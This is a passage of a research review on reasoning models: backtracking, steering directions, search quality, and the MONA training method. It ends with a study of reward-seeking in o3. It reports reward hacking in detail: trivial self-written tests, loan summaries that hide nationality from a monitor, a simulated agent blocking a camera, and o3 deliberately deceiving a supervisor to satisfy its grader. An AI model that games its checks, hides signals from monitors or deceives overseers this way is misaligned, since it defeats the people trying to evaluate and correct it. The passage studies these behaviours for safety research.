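A model can also drop its whole approach and try another. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) looked for such shifts in Qwen and Llama models trained with GRPO, using over a million responses from different stages of training. The tasks were mathematics, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars out of the way. GPT-4o judged whether each response changed strategy partway through, and its judgments agreed well with those of human raters.

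Only 6.31% of responses contained a shift, and shifts did not become more useful as training went on. The mathematics results are more informative than the Rush Hour results because the models solved almost none of the Rush Hour puzzles.

| Model | Responses with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.7% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5% | 28.2% | 66.1% |
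| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.0% | 28.2% | 45.7% |

Difficult problems probably cause both shifts and wrong answers. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared responses to the same problem, the penalty for the smallest model fell from 18 points to about 8. The remaining penalty may have a similar cause, since a model has more reason to change course when an attempt is going badly. Their results support their description of shifts as symptoms of unstable reasoning, but don't show that shifting made any response worse.

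Their intervention suggests the opposite. They had the models answer each problem again with a prompt saying they needed to reconsider, and the smallest model's accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. About 50,600 wrong answers became right and 23,500 right answers became wrong. The gain was larger where the model had been uncertain the first time. So reconsidering can help a model that rarely does it well unprompted. The models were also weak and had little training, which had raised the smallest one's accuracy only from 31% to 35%.

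The choice of which checks to study therefore matters. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model got right about half the time and examined sentences written before its answer was settled, when a new plan could still change it. Kang and colleagues examined the text after the model's first answer, which was usually right. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro counted only complete changes of method, and compared whole responses without removing the change of method from any of them.

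How much a check can help also depends on how precisely it locates the error. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) models reflection mathematically as a diagnosis of where a solution first went wrong. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps with two options at each, which makes about a million paths. Learning that the first mistake was at the fifth step rules out every path that starts with the same five steps, or about 33,000, while learning only that the path failed rules out just that path. A model that writes "this seems wrong" and starts again at random therefore gains very little from the check.

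### Directions that trigger backtracking

Researchers can also look inside the network for what triggers a change of approach. A network's internal state at each token is a long list of numbers called activations. If the activations differ consistently before a certain behaviour, researchers can try steering, which means adding that difference to the activations as the network writes and seeing whether the behaviour follows.

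In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3.1-8B and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it by training it to imitate R1. They averaged the activations from roughly 8 to 13 tokens before the reasoning model backtracked, usually at the start of the previous sentence, and subtracted the average over the whole text. Adding the resulting direction made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often.

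They then computed a direction from the base model's activations as it read the same text. Its cosine similarity to the first direction was 0.74 (1 would mean the same direction), and it was about as effective at making the reasoning model backtrack. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. Something in the base model therefore already responded to places where backtracking would be appropriate, and fine-tuning connected it to backtracking itself.

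The direction did not simply raise the probability of the word "wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract. But it is only part of the mechanism, since it was often present where the model did not backtrack and sometimes absent where it did. Random noise also produced some extra "waits". Ward and colleagues think several such signals may act together. They measured backtracking by counting words, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra backtracking corrected anything.

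Their reasoning model had learned by imitation, which may be why steering had no effect on the base model. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared nine reasoning models with their base models. Four were Open-Reasoner-Zero models, which were trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, as R1-Zero was. Four others were trained to imitate R1, and one was trained with both methods.

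They built a hybrid of each pair:

1. A small network sorts the reasoning model's sentences by their activations into between 5 and 15 kinds, such as verifying a result.
2. For each kind, the researchers find a direction that makes the base model reason in that way.
3. The base model writes the solution. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token, the program reads off which kind of reasoning the reasoning model is engaged in and steers the base model towards it.

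On three sets of mathematics problems, the hybrids closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model when the reasoning model was trained with reinforcement learning, but only 11% when it was trained by imitation. On grade-school problems, steering raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter base model from 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the 97.2% of its reasoning counterpart. The program steered only 5% to 12% of the tokens. When it picked the kind of reasoning at random, the hybrids closed 20% to 28% of the gap.

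Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while imitation adds new ones. This agrees with the Countdown experiments and comes much closer to explaining the mechanism. However, the hybrid uses the trained model at every token, so the base model never has to determine when to verify or backtrack. That timing may be the difficult part, and the experiment doesn't explain how the trained model determines it.

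### Backtracking without text

A few experimental models reason without writing out their steps. Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it produces each token. Its final layers can decode the state after any number of passes, so researchers can see which answer the model would give at each point.

Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, gave Huginn 260 four-option multiple-choice questions and read off its answer after each of 30 passes. On a question about what starfish are, given that they aren't fish, the model at first spread its probability fairly evenly, then favoured "fish", and later switched to the correct answer, "echinoderm".

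Cui and Ye counted a switch as backtracking if one answer led for at least three passes, then another led for at least three and became the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases, and the final answer was right in 52% of them. Accuracy was 34% higher than in the other cases. This difference is probably relative, which would make accuracy in the other cases about 39%. If it were 34 percentage points, their accuracy would be 18%, which is worse than guessing.

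In 72% of switches, the model abandoned the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. Cui and Ye compare this with a chance rate of 25%, but all three of their categories of abandoned answer are wrong answers, so a third is a fairer baseline, and 72% is still well above it. The model also used 54% more deliberation passes when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated.

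Here backtracking is associated with better answers, whereas d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found the opposite in written mathematics. The two kinds of backtracking are quite different. A written change of strategy usually follows many lines of failed work. Huginn's early leading answer may just reflect an unfinished calculation, in which case a switch means that the later passes finished the calculation. Cui and Ye did not test the effect of blocking switches, but their results suggest that a model can revise an answer without writing about the revision.

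A stricter test compares a model's internal states with the intermediate results of a known algorithm. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) does this for models that search for paths through a network of points without writing out their steps. One candidate algorithm spreads out from the starting point one link at a time, and another works backwards from the possible destinations. Each predicts a different set of points at every stage, so researchers can compare both sets with the model's states.

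### Systematic or wandering search

Even if backtracking changes answers, a model may still search badly. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) argue in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* that current models wander rather than search systematically. They call a search systematic if it reaches a solution, every move follows the rules, and every step either leads to a solution or rules out an alternative.

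To see why wandering matters, imagine a tree in which each branch splits in two, with $m$ solutions among the tips at depth $d$. A searcher that overlooks a branch now and then, but keeps any given one with probability $q$, finds at least one solution with probability

$$p = 1 - (1 - q^{\,d-1})^m.$$

For $q = 0.95$, this gives:

| Depth | One solution | Eight solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | over 99% |
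| 50 | 8% | 49% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 5% |

When a problem has several solutions and a shallow tree, the careless searcher looks nearly perfect, so a test of such problems would not reveal its weakness. The formula is only a rough guide because it treats the solutions as independent, although neighbouring tips share most of their branches.

Lu and colleagues had models write their reasoning in a fixed notation that a program could check. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 tried to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8, it kept returning to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which is 19. Alibaba's QwQ-32B alternated about 90 times between two failed attempts at the same puzzle, until it ran out of tokens. Other models skipped parts of the search or returned to the wrong point after a dead end.

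In a numerical test, six models had to list every distinct ordering of a set of items, some of them identical. As the number of orderings grew, all six, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, found a smaller share of them, and the share fell faster for the smaller models.

The failures are real, but the label may be too harsh. By this definition, a careful search that runs out of time is not systematic, because it never reaches a solution. Long lists also test whether a model keeps copying to the end as much as they test its search, and o3 could have written a short program to produce the orderings if it had been allowed to run one. The six models date from the first half of 2025. OpenAI's 2026 models have since settled open mathematical problems, so newer models can presumably search much deeper before getting lost.

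### Habit or choice

A model can write "let me verify" out of habit, because the text or its own internal state resembles occasions when checking led to reward in training. It can also choose to check, by predicting the outcome with and without the check and taking the better option. Only this kind of choice would count against myopic cognition, because the habit doesn't require foresight.

Most of the tests so far can't distinguish checks made by choice from checks made out of habit, because either kind can correct an answer. Counting the checks that changed nothing doesn't help either, because checks made by choice can also find nothing wrong, just as a person who chooses to look over a tax return usually finds no mistakes.

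Some evidence suggests that models backtrack and verify out of habit. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) studied models trained on a mixture of plain solutions and R1's backtracking ones. If a response began with "Okay" or "Alright", the model backtracked and verified, while openings such as "To" led to a shorter, more direct solution to the same question. When the models chose the style themselves, they followed incidental wording rather than the structure of the problem. They backtracked on factual questions, where it hurt, and did too little of it on arithmetic with unusual rules, where it would have helped. Kang and colleagues' finding that models reflect more on easy problems fits the same pattern. But many of these models had learned by imitating R1, which could easily have taught them to write what looks like checking without teaching them when checking helps.

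Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Aha Moments*, however, that the model tends to write reflective sentences where it is less certain of its words. Uncertainty is a sensible reason to reflect, but the model could be doing so out of habit as easily as by choice.

Nikankin and colleagues found the best hint of foresight. They trained a small classifier to read a model's activations during one step and predict whether the rest of the solution would need that step. The classifier was right at least 80% of the time, using only activations from before the model wrote anything further. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given only the text, was right at most 60% of the time. The activations therefore contain information about whether a step will be needed later, but the result doesn't show whether the model uses that information. Researchers could test this by altering the signal and checking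 whether the model drops steps it would have kept.

The general test for foresight is to change what an output leads to. For checking, this means changing how much a check adds to the score. In the example where checking raises accuracy from 40% to 70%, suppose an experimenter tells the model that a right answer scores one point and each check deducts a fraction of a point. A model that compares results should stop checking once the deduction exceeds 0.3 points. On problems where checking raises accuracy only to 50%, it should stop at 0.1, whereas a model that checks out of habit would have no such thresholds.

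Mentioning a penalty for checking might itself make a model write less, so the experiment needs a control in which the same penalty applies whether or not the model checks. The wording is then nearly identical, but skipping the check gains nothing. The experiment also works only if the stated score influences the model, which it may not. An experimenter could avoid that problem by making the check useless instead, for example by telling the model that its calculator now returns random numbers. Starting some responses with "Okay" and others with "To" would then help show whether checking is a habit or a choice, since a habit should vary with the opening word and a choice should vary with what the model was told about the calculator.

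Even a model that passed might have learned a more general habit, such as ignoring tools that a prompt describes as broken. Testing it with several unfamiliar costs and faults would make this explanation less likely, especially if the model stopped checking near the right threshold each time. Internal evidence could be stronger, but researchers would need to find where the network represents the expected result of checking, change only that, and see whether the model still checks. The directions that Ward, Venhoff and their colleagues found don't provide this test, because they switch the behaviour on directly.

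## MONA, a training method that removes credit between steps

It is hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether it looks ahead, but developers can control how far ahead training rewards it for looking. If training credited each token only with its own immediate reward, the model in the checking example would never learn to check. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) introduces Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a method from Google DeepMind for tasks that take several steps. It cuts off credit between steps rather than between tokens, so a step gets no credit for rewards that arrive in later steps. Instead, an overseer, who may be a person or another model, rates each step by how useful it seems for the rest of the task.

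MONA is meant to prevent reward hacking that the overseer would not notice. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user who then rates it highly. In multi-step reward hacking, the model earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps. For example, a model might block a sensor and later do something that the sensor would have detected.

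Farquhar and colleagues consider multi-step hacking more dangerous than single-step hacking because several steps give a model more ways to deceive an overseer. Early steps can also undermine the evaluation of later ones or lead to situations that nobody knows how to judge.

### What counts as a step

In MONA, a step ends when the model receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could take into account, so a whole chain of thought and the answer after it are one step if nothing interrupts them. R1-Zero wrote one response to each problem and then received one score, so each of its episodes had a single step. Its training was therefore myopic in MONA's sense, even though it credited early tokens for an answer thousands of tokens later.

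This changes once a model calls tools. When o3 writes a test program, runs it and reads the output, the output comes from the environment, so whatever o3 writes next belongs to a new step. Ordinary training can reinforce writing the test because it later led to a correct submission. MONA would reinforce it only if the overseer thought, before seeing any result, that it was a good idea. An experienced programmer would probably approve of comparing a fast program with a slow one, but might not approve of an equally useful trick that no programmer had seen before.

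| Training | Credit between tokens in a response | Credit between responses |
|---|---|---|
| Each token credited only with its own reward | No | No |
| R1-Zero, with one response per problem | Yes | Not applicable |
| Model with tools, ordinary training | Yes | Yes |
| Model with tools, MONA | Yes | No, but an overseer rates each response |

In a conversation, too, the user's reply to a chatbot's question starts a new step. Ordinary training over the whole conversation could reward the chatbot for asking a question that makes the user easier to please later. RLHF usually scores one response at a time, and David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that RLHF is "basically MONA already".

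### The three objectives

Let $s_i$ be the situation at step $i$, which for a language model is all the text so far, and let $a$ be the model's action, such as a complete response. If the episode has $K$ steps, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximizes

$$r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{K} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right],$$

where $r$ is the reward for a step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The one-step objective drops the sum of later rewards and keeps

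$$r(s_i, a).$$

A model trained this way has no reason to prepare for anything, unless the reward for the present step already takes the future into account. MONA provides such a reward by adding an approval term:

$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward from the task, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

The policy-gradient formula shows how little has to change in practice. Let $G_k$ be the sum of the pushes $g_t$ on all tokens in step $k$, and $r_k$ the reward for that step, including any approval. Without discounting, the two methods update the model in these directions:

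$$\text{ordinary:}\;\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} (r_k + r_{k+1} + \dots + r_K)\,G_k \qquad\qquad \text{MONA:}\;\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k\,G_k$$

With a single step, both reduce to $r_1 G_1$. R1-Zero's training would have been the same under MONA unless DeepSeek had added an approval score.

Process rewards alone do not make training myopic. As Lindner told Filan, developers of reasoning models who use process rewards typically still optimize the sum of rewards over all steps.

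### What the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that when an agent trained with MONA chooses an action, it has an incentive to control the immediate reward, the overseer's approval and the action's immediate result, but not later states or rewards. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control all of these.

The proof uses a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that thing, to a reward in its objective. In ordinary training, the decision affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and each state affects a reward in the objective. Under MONA, the decision still affects later states, but no arrow leads from them to anything in the objective.

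The theorem leaves the agent with an incentive to make the overseer think well of its action, whether or not the action is good. It also concerns what the objective rewards, and a trained model may have different goals. In their blog post on *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah grant that a model might reason about its own goals within a single step, then take an action that commits its later selves to pursuing them. Training would not reward this, but it might, for other reasons, happen to favour models that think this way.

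### Learning to write easy tests

In the main experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash some control over its own score. The model solved short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests for a problem, each with an input and the expected output. It then wrote a program, and the score depended on how many of those tests the program passed.

The set-up stands in for work such as research, where developers may be unable to measure success independently and may have to rely partly on the AI's own checks. A second copy of Gemini rated the tests. Its instructions were to give a full point for a test with a valid input and a correct output, and 0.3 points if only one of the two was right. The instructions included nothing about whether the ten tests covered the problem. The reward for the tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for the program.

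Suppose trivial tests get a quality score of 0.8 and thorough ones 0.9, and the model's program then scores 1.0 on the trivial tests and 0.6 on the thorough ones.

| Tests | Weighted reward for tests | Reward for program | Credit to the tests, ordinary training | Credit to the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.08 |
| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.09 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial tests by a wide margin. Even if the rater gave them a quality score of zero, their total would fall only to 1.00. MONA favours the thorough tests because only the rater's score counts in the first step, and the rater slightly prefers them.

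The real experiment used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Each problem had 10 to 20 reference tests, which showed whether a program really solved it. The researchers ran each method ten times with the same rewards, so the methods differed only in whether the step where the model wrote its own tests received credit for the program.

Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers prompted it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. At first its programs contained obvious mistakes, such as returning the larger of two numbers when the problem asked for the smaller. After 300 to 400 training steps, both versions wrote better programs, but the tests they wrote differed. For a problem that asked for the first and last letter of every word in a string to be capitalized, the ordinary model tested only single words and the empty string, while the MONA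 model also tested whole sentences.

By about 500 steps, the ordinary model was usually writing the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, so its program passed all ten by returning the list unchanged. The MONA model called Python's sorting function. Later the ordinary model settled on a more consistent strategy of writing programs that returned a fixed value matching the one repeated test.

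As a result, the ordinary model earned more measured reward than the MONA model but wrote worse programs, as judged by the reference tests. Both models tried the hacking strategy during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

Part of the incentive to write trivial tests came from a penalty of 0.002 points per character of code. A typical program lost between 0.2 and 1 point, which is a lot when passing every test earns 1 point. Trivial tests were easy to pass and also allowed a very short program, so they raised the reward in two ways. Because the setup included this penalty and the instruction to program badly, the experiment can show how credit between steps produces such a hack, but not how often ordinary coding agents would learn one.

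### When approval depends on outcomes

A second experiment tests the effect of letting the overseer use real results to decide what to approve. The model first summarized an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. By design, the applicant's nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4 points.

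Ordinary training pushed the score above that limit, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in the applications, the model's performance fell sharply, so its decisions depended on nationality. The summaries seem to have conveyed nationality through their tone. Given the same finances, the model described a Welsh applicant, whom it should accept, more favourably than an English one. The model trained with MONA scored close to 0.4 and did not use nationality.

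The researchers then changed approval to the score of a loan decision made from the summary by a frozen copy of the model, which training did not alter. Training was still myopic, but the hack returned because approval now included the outcome. The model learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen copy made decisions based on nationality.

An overseer's approval can depend on outcomes to different degrees. In the safest method in the paper, the overseer asks whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. The overseer could instead predict how useful the action will be if the AI continues, which allows for plans the overseer could recognize but not carry out. A prediction market would be more accurate, but traders might notice the hidden nationality signal and correctly forecast a high score without asking whether anyone would want it. If the overseer plays out the real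 episode and bases approval on the final reward, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

### The camera and the boxes

To study longer tasks, Farquhar and colleagues used a simple simulated four-by-four grid in which every move is a step. The agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. Each box in the hole earns 1 point, so the agent can score higher by blocking the camera's view with a box and then getting both boxes into the hole.

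Approval was set to the future reward that an agent following the intended strategy could expect from each position. The experiment also varied how many moves ahead the objective counted rewards. The agent pushed in a single box, as intended, when the horizon was one move, which is MONA, but learned to block the camera when the horizon was long.

Adding random errors to the approval made the agent less competent at short horizons, but somewhat longer horizons, which Lindner described as something like five to fifteen moves, still gave good behaviour without hacking. He and Filan agreed that consistent errors could do more harm than random ones.

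A longer horizon does not always increase reward or risk. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100 over three steps, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that counts only the first step picks the first path, which totals 91. An agent that counts two steps compares −9 with 9 and picks the second path, which totals −91. Similarly, a short-sighted agent can start a multi-step hack because its first step happens to look best, so MONA can't rule out hacking.

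Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect approval with a learned one. One classifier estimated the chance that a move belonged to the intended behaviour, another the chance that it belonged to the hack, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second.

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
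| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows confirm the original contrast, but they come from results Google DeepMind had released, not from a new training run. The third row comes from Heath's own experiments, which mostly used one run per setting and at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that usually fails to push in even one box has little chance to push in two, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence about learned approval. Longer training could make the agent competent or bring the hack back.

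### Can approval reward a long plan?

Richard Ngo argued in 2020, before MONA, that myopic training on approval would not prevent long-term manipulation. In his example, an AI writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book. If the rest contains pro-AI propaganda that would persuade the overseer, they may approve of the first paragraph because it leads there. Training then reinforces a plan for the whole book, even though each update covers only one paragraph.

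A result in Farquhar and colleagues' own paper lends this some support. They prove that if approval equals the future reward the best possible agent could expect, MONA produces an agent that is optimal for the original reward. If that reward has a loophole, the optimal agent may exploit it. Myopic optimization therefore provides no protection when the overseer predicts rewards perfectly and approves of whatever leads to them.

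When Filan put Ngo's argument to him, Lindner accepted that a manipulative strategy could earn the most approval. But he thought training was unlikely to find it, because the early moves of a reward hack usually look strange even to people who don't see where they lead, and so earn less approval than sensible moves.

Filan replied with a deliberately far-fetched story in which approval rises step by step. An AI that makes chemicals happens to make one that is mildly intoxicating. The overseer expects to feel good and rate the product highly later, so they approve of it now. Slightly stronger versions then earn slightly more approval. Lindner did not object to the story's logic, but saw it as another case of outcomes leaking into approval.

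This narrows the disagreement to what the overseer understands. An overseer who does not foresee the high reward has no reason to approve of the moves that lead to it, and one who foresees both the reward and the bad means will disapprove. The problem arises when the overseer can tell that a plan will succeed but not that it will succeed by bad means. Lindner expects this to be rare. Filan suggested that it could happen whenever an AI hands work to something else that pursues a target, such as a company or another program, because the overseer may know that the target will be met but not how. Many large tasks involve delegating work, so such cases may be fairly common.

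Ngo also doubted that approval could be both useful and safe. An overseer needs very detailed foresight to reward an AI for making the right bolts for a rocket months before launch, and he thought that much foresight would also be enough to reward manipulation. The loan experiment suggests that approval can be both useful and safe, at least in a simple task. A monitor that only looked for mentions of nationality was enough to produce good decisions, while approval based on results brought the hack back. But each application had only a few facts, and the summary could repeat them all, so the overseer needed very little foresight.

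### Removing an incentive without adding an opposite one

Filan also asked why the MONA model did not write trivial tests anyway, since they are correct, short and easy to write. If the rater judged tests only on correctness, trivial tests would score as well as thorough ones, and training would favor neither.

Lindner gave two reasons. The model was not inclined to write trivial tests, and the rater probably gave a little extra credit for variety even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. He thought a human overseer would do the same, because ten identical tests look odd. The team had not tried a rater that judged correctness alone, so it is unclear how much of the good result depended on the rater's preference for variety.

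Accidental differences could matter more in the loan task. A model's summaries might happen to differ slightly between Welsh and English applicants. MONA does not reward the summary for this difference, but it does reward the second step for detecting it and using it to make the decision. Lindner guessed that stronger training might have found a usable trace of nationality, and thought such accidents were more likely here because nationality was a single binary fact. Hacks that depend on passing more information would be harder to find by chance.

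These doubts don't undermine the comparison, since both models had the same starting point and rater. The grid experiments also provide evidence that MONA does more than preserve good behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues started one agent with a strategy of always blocking the camera, and MONA trained it to stop. However, the approval in that test was perfect, so it actively favoured the intended behaviour.

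### Move 37 and the cost in performance

AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no overseer would have seen its value in advance. In Go, the final score measures exactly what the developers want, so they would gain nothing by giving up the move. When the score is unreliable, a strategy that nobody understands might be brilliant or might exploit a flaw in the score, and using MONA means giving up both kinds of strategy.

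Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the example overstated MONA's drawback. Commentators found move 37 unusual but did not dismiss it, and some of the surprising openings that Go programs discovered make sense to people after about ten more moves. He proposed training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur. Lindner liked the idea and expected MONA to reach well beyond human level in areas where judging an idea is easier than coming up with it. He said he often recognizes that a student's research proposal is excellent even though he could not have thought of it himself.

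Theory supports a modest version of this hope. If approval equals the future reward that an expert would go on to obtain, then an agent perfectly optimized under MONA earns at least as much reward as the expert. The agent picks the action from which the expert would go on to obtain the most reward, which may not be the action the expert would have picked. How much this improves performance in practice is an open question. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, for which they considered better monitoring sufficient.

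### Hacks that fit inside one step

MONA does not prevent single-step reward hacking. In the programming experiment, models sometimes wrote thorough tests and then a program that recognized each test input and returned the expected output without solving the problem. The length penalty removed the incentive to do this, because a program with a separate case for every test is long. Farquhar and colleagues argue that developers can usually detect and fix such hacks more easily than hacks spread over several steps.

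That argument depends on keeping steps short. Lindner advised choosing the longest step in which the model could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people could not undo. For a research agent, an overseer might judge its approach after an hour instead of its results after a day. But a more capable model can do more in an hour, so the longest safe step gets shorter as models improve.

Reasoning models already take very long steps, and outcome training can reinforce any strategy that fits within one step. Lindner suggested to Filan that strange text in a chain of thought could be a kind of multi-step reward hacking if it helps a model earn a reward at the end. By the paper's definition, it would be single-step hacking because the environment gives no reward or response before the end, so MONA would not prevent it.

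Developers could change this by scoring parts of the chain of thought separately, because each new reward marks the end of a step. A commenter on the blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah outlined such a scheme. A person compares two possible next steps in a solution while AI debaters point out flaws in each. The person prefers steps that people can follow over leaps they can't, even when the leap is correct. A judge model learns to imitate these choices and supplies the approval.

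The scheme would discourage private language, but it would also stop a correct final answer from directly reinforcing the steps that led to it. Backtracking would become more common only if the overseer recognized a good moment to start over before seeing whether the new attempt worked.

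## Reward-seeking in successive versions of o3

A model that checks its work may be aiming at a right answer or at a high score. If the program that scores its responses is accurate, both aims lead to the same responses, so training can't favor one over the other. The aims lead to different responses when the score doesn't match the intended task, as when Gemini wrote trivial tests for its own programs.

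To tell these aims apart, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to build capability and included no safety training. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (whatever scores or monitors its output) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model can hack its reward without being reward-seeking, for example by skipping difficult tests out of habit.

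### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that reward shapes a model but doesn't automatically become its goal. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and those computations don't have to involve thinking about reward. In the checking example, likewise, the score changes the single parameter, but the parameter doesn't represent anything about the score.

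Turner concludes that reinforcement learning is unlikely to produce agents that mainly value reward itself. One objection is that if a model happened to think about reward before a successful action, training would reinforce that thought. Turner replies that a robot rewarded for putting away rubbish near a blue wall might also think about the wall, yet nobody expects it to come to value blue walls.

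The reply seems weaker for a language model. Its pretraining data includes text about graders and benchmarks, and it often encounters test files in its training tasks. Some of its sampled responses will therefore mention the grader, and reasoning about the grader can raise its score in a way that reasoning about a wall can't.

### Giving o3 a belief about its grader

One late version of o3 was asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained stray metadata showing that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should please the grader and answered 4. The researchers selected this transcript, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour is. Models may also recognize a test like this. When GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, faced a similar conflict over coding style, it treated it as a test and wrote the code that users would want.

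The researchers therefore changed what the model believed through fine-tuning and left the prompts alone. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), their full paper, describes the procedure:

1. They describe a fictional world in which some party prefers one of two equivalent ways to write Python code. The parties are the grader, the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. One choice is between building a list with a loop and building it with a one-line expression called a comprehension. The others concern quotation marks and error handling.
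2. A language model turns each description into about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers.
3. They fine-tune one copy of o3 on two sets of documents with opposite preferences. In one case, the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops. A second copy reads the reverse.
4. Both copies get the same programming tasks, and the researchers compare how often each writes comprehensions.

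The documents describe what the parties want but never how AI models behave, so a model can't produce the effect by imitating AI models in the text.

The opposing preferences solve a problem the researchers found in earlier trials with one party at a time. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law favoured comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership would want to follow EU law, so it wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that wanted to help users might infer their preferences from the grader's, unless the documents say that users want the opposite.

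Let $a$ be how often the first copy, which learned that the grader wants comprehensions, writes them, and let $b$ be how often the second copy does. The gap in the grader's favour is

$$\ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{b}{1-b}.$$

Each term is the logarithm of the odds. A plain percentage would have little room to change for a feature that a model almost always or almost never uses.

The researchers tested four versions of o3, fine-tuning 36 copies of each to cover every combination of six pairs of parties, three coding choices and two directions. Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, the gap between the grader and each of the three other parties grew from the earliest version to the latest, with an estimated probability close to 1 in each case. The gaps among the other parties changed much less, which is evidence against a general increase in responsiveness to authority.

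The gap between the grader and other parties clearly grew on short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise. On longer exercises with tools, the probability that it had grown was only 60% to 81%, depending on which party was compared with the grader. On ethical dilemmas, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

### A broken promise

A separate experiment used documents about honesty. For both an early and a late version of o3, one copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and another copy learned the reverse.

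In the promise task, the model has to write a program but can't edit the file without administrator rights. To get them, it must promise a supervisor that it will never use the editing tool, which it needs. It can then keep the promise and admit that it can't finish, or break the promise and complete the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise, grader wants completion | Broke promise, grader wants honesty | Difference | Log-odds gap |
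|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

For the late version, the first rate gives $\ln(0.87/0.13) = 1.90$ and the second $\ln(0.09/0.91) = -2.31$, a gap of about 4.2, so the odds of a broken promise were about 68 times as high when the model had learned that the grader favored completion. For the early version, they were about twice as high.

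The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it read any documents, so those documents had not taught it to break promises. Its behaviour changed when it read that the grader wanted honesty, even though the same documents also described the leadership as wanting the task done. Siding with the grader can therefore make a model more honest, but that honesty would depend on what the model thinks the grader wants. Both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking in the early version to well below its original rate, probably because both drew attention to honesty.

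In a second task, where the model is under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, the gap was again small in the early version and large in the late version.

In one selected transcript, the late version's chain of thought cited the leadership's rule against lying. It predicted that an honest admission would leave the unit tests failing and that the grader would mark this as a failure. It described the plan as explicit deception, and the model then made the promise and used the tool. The prediction about the grader appears to have guided the model's action. One transcript can't show how often that happens, and in other responses the model may simply have associated a behaviour with the grader's approval.

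### Could something else explain the growth?

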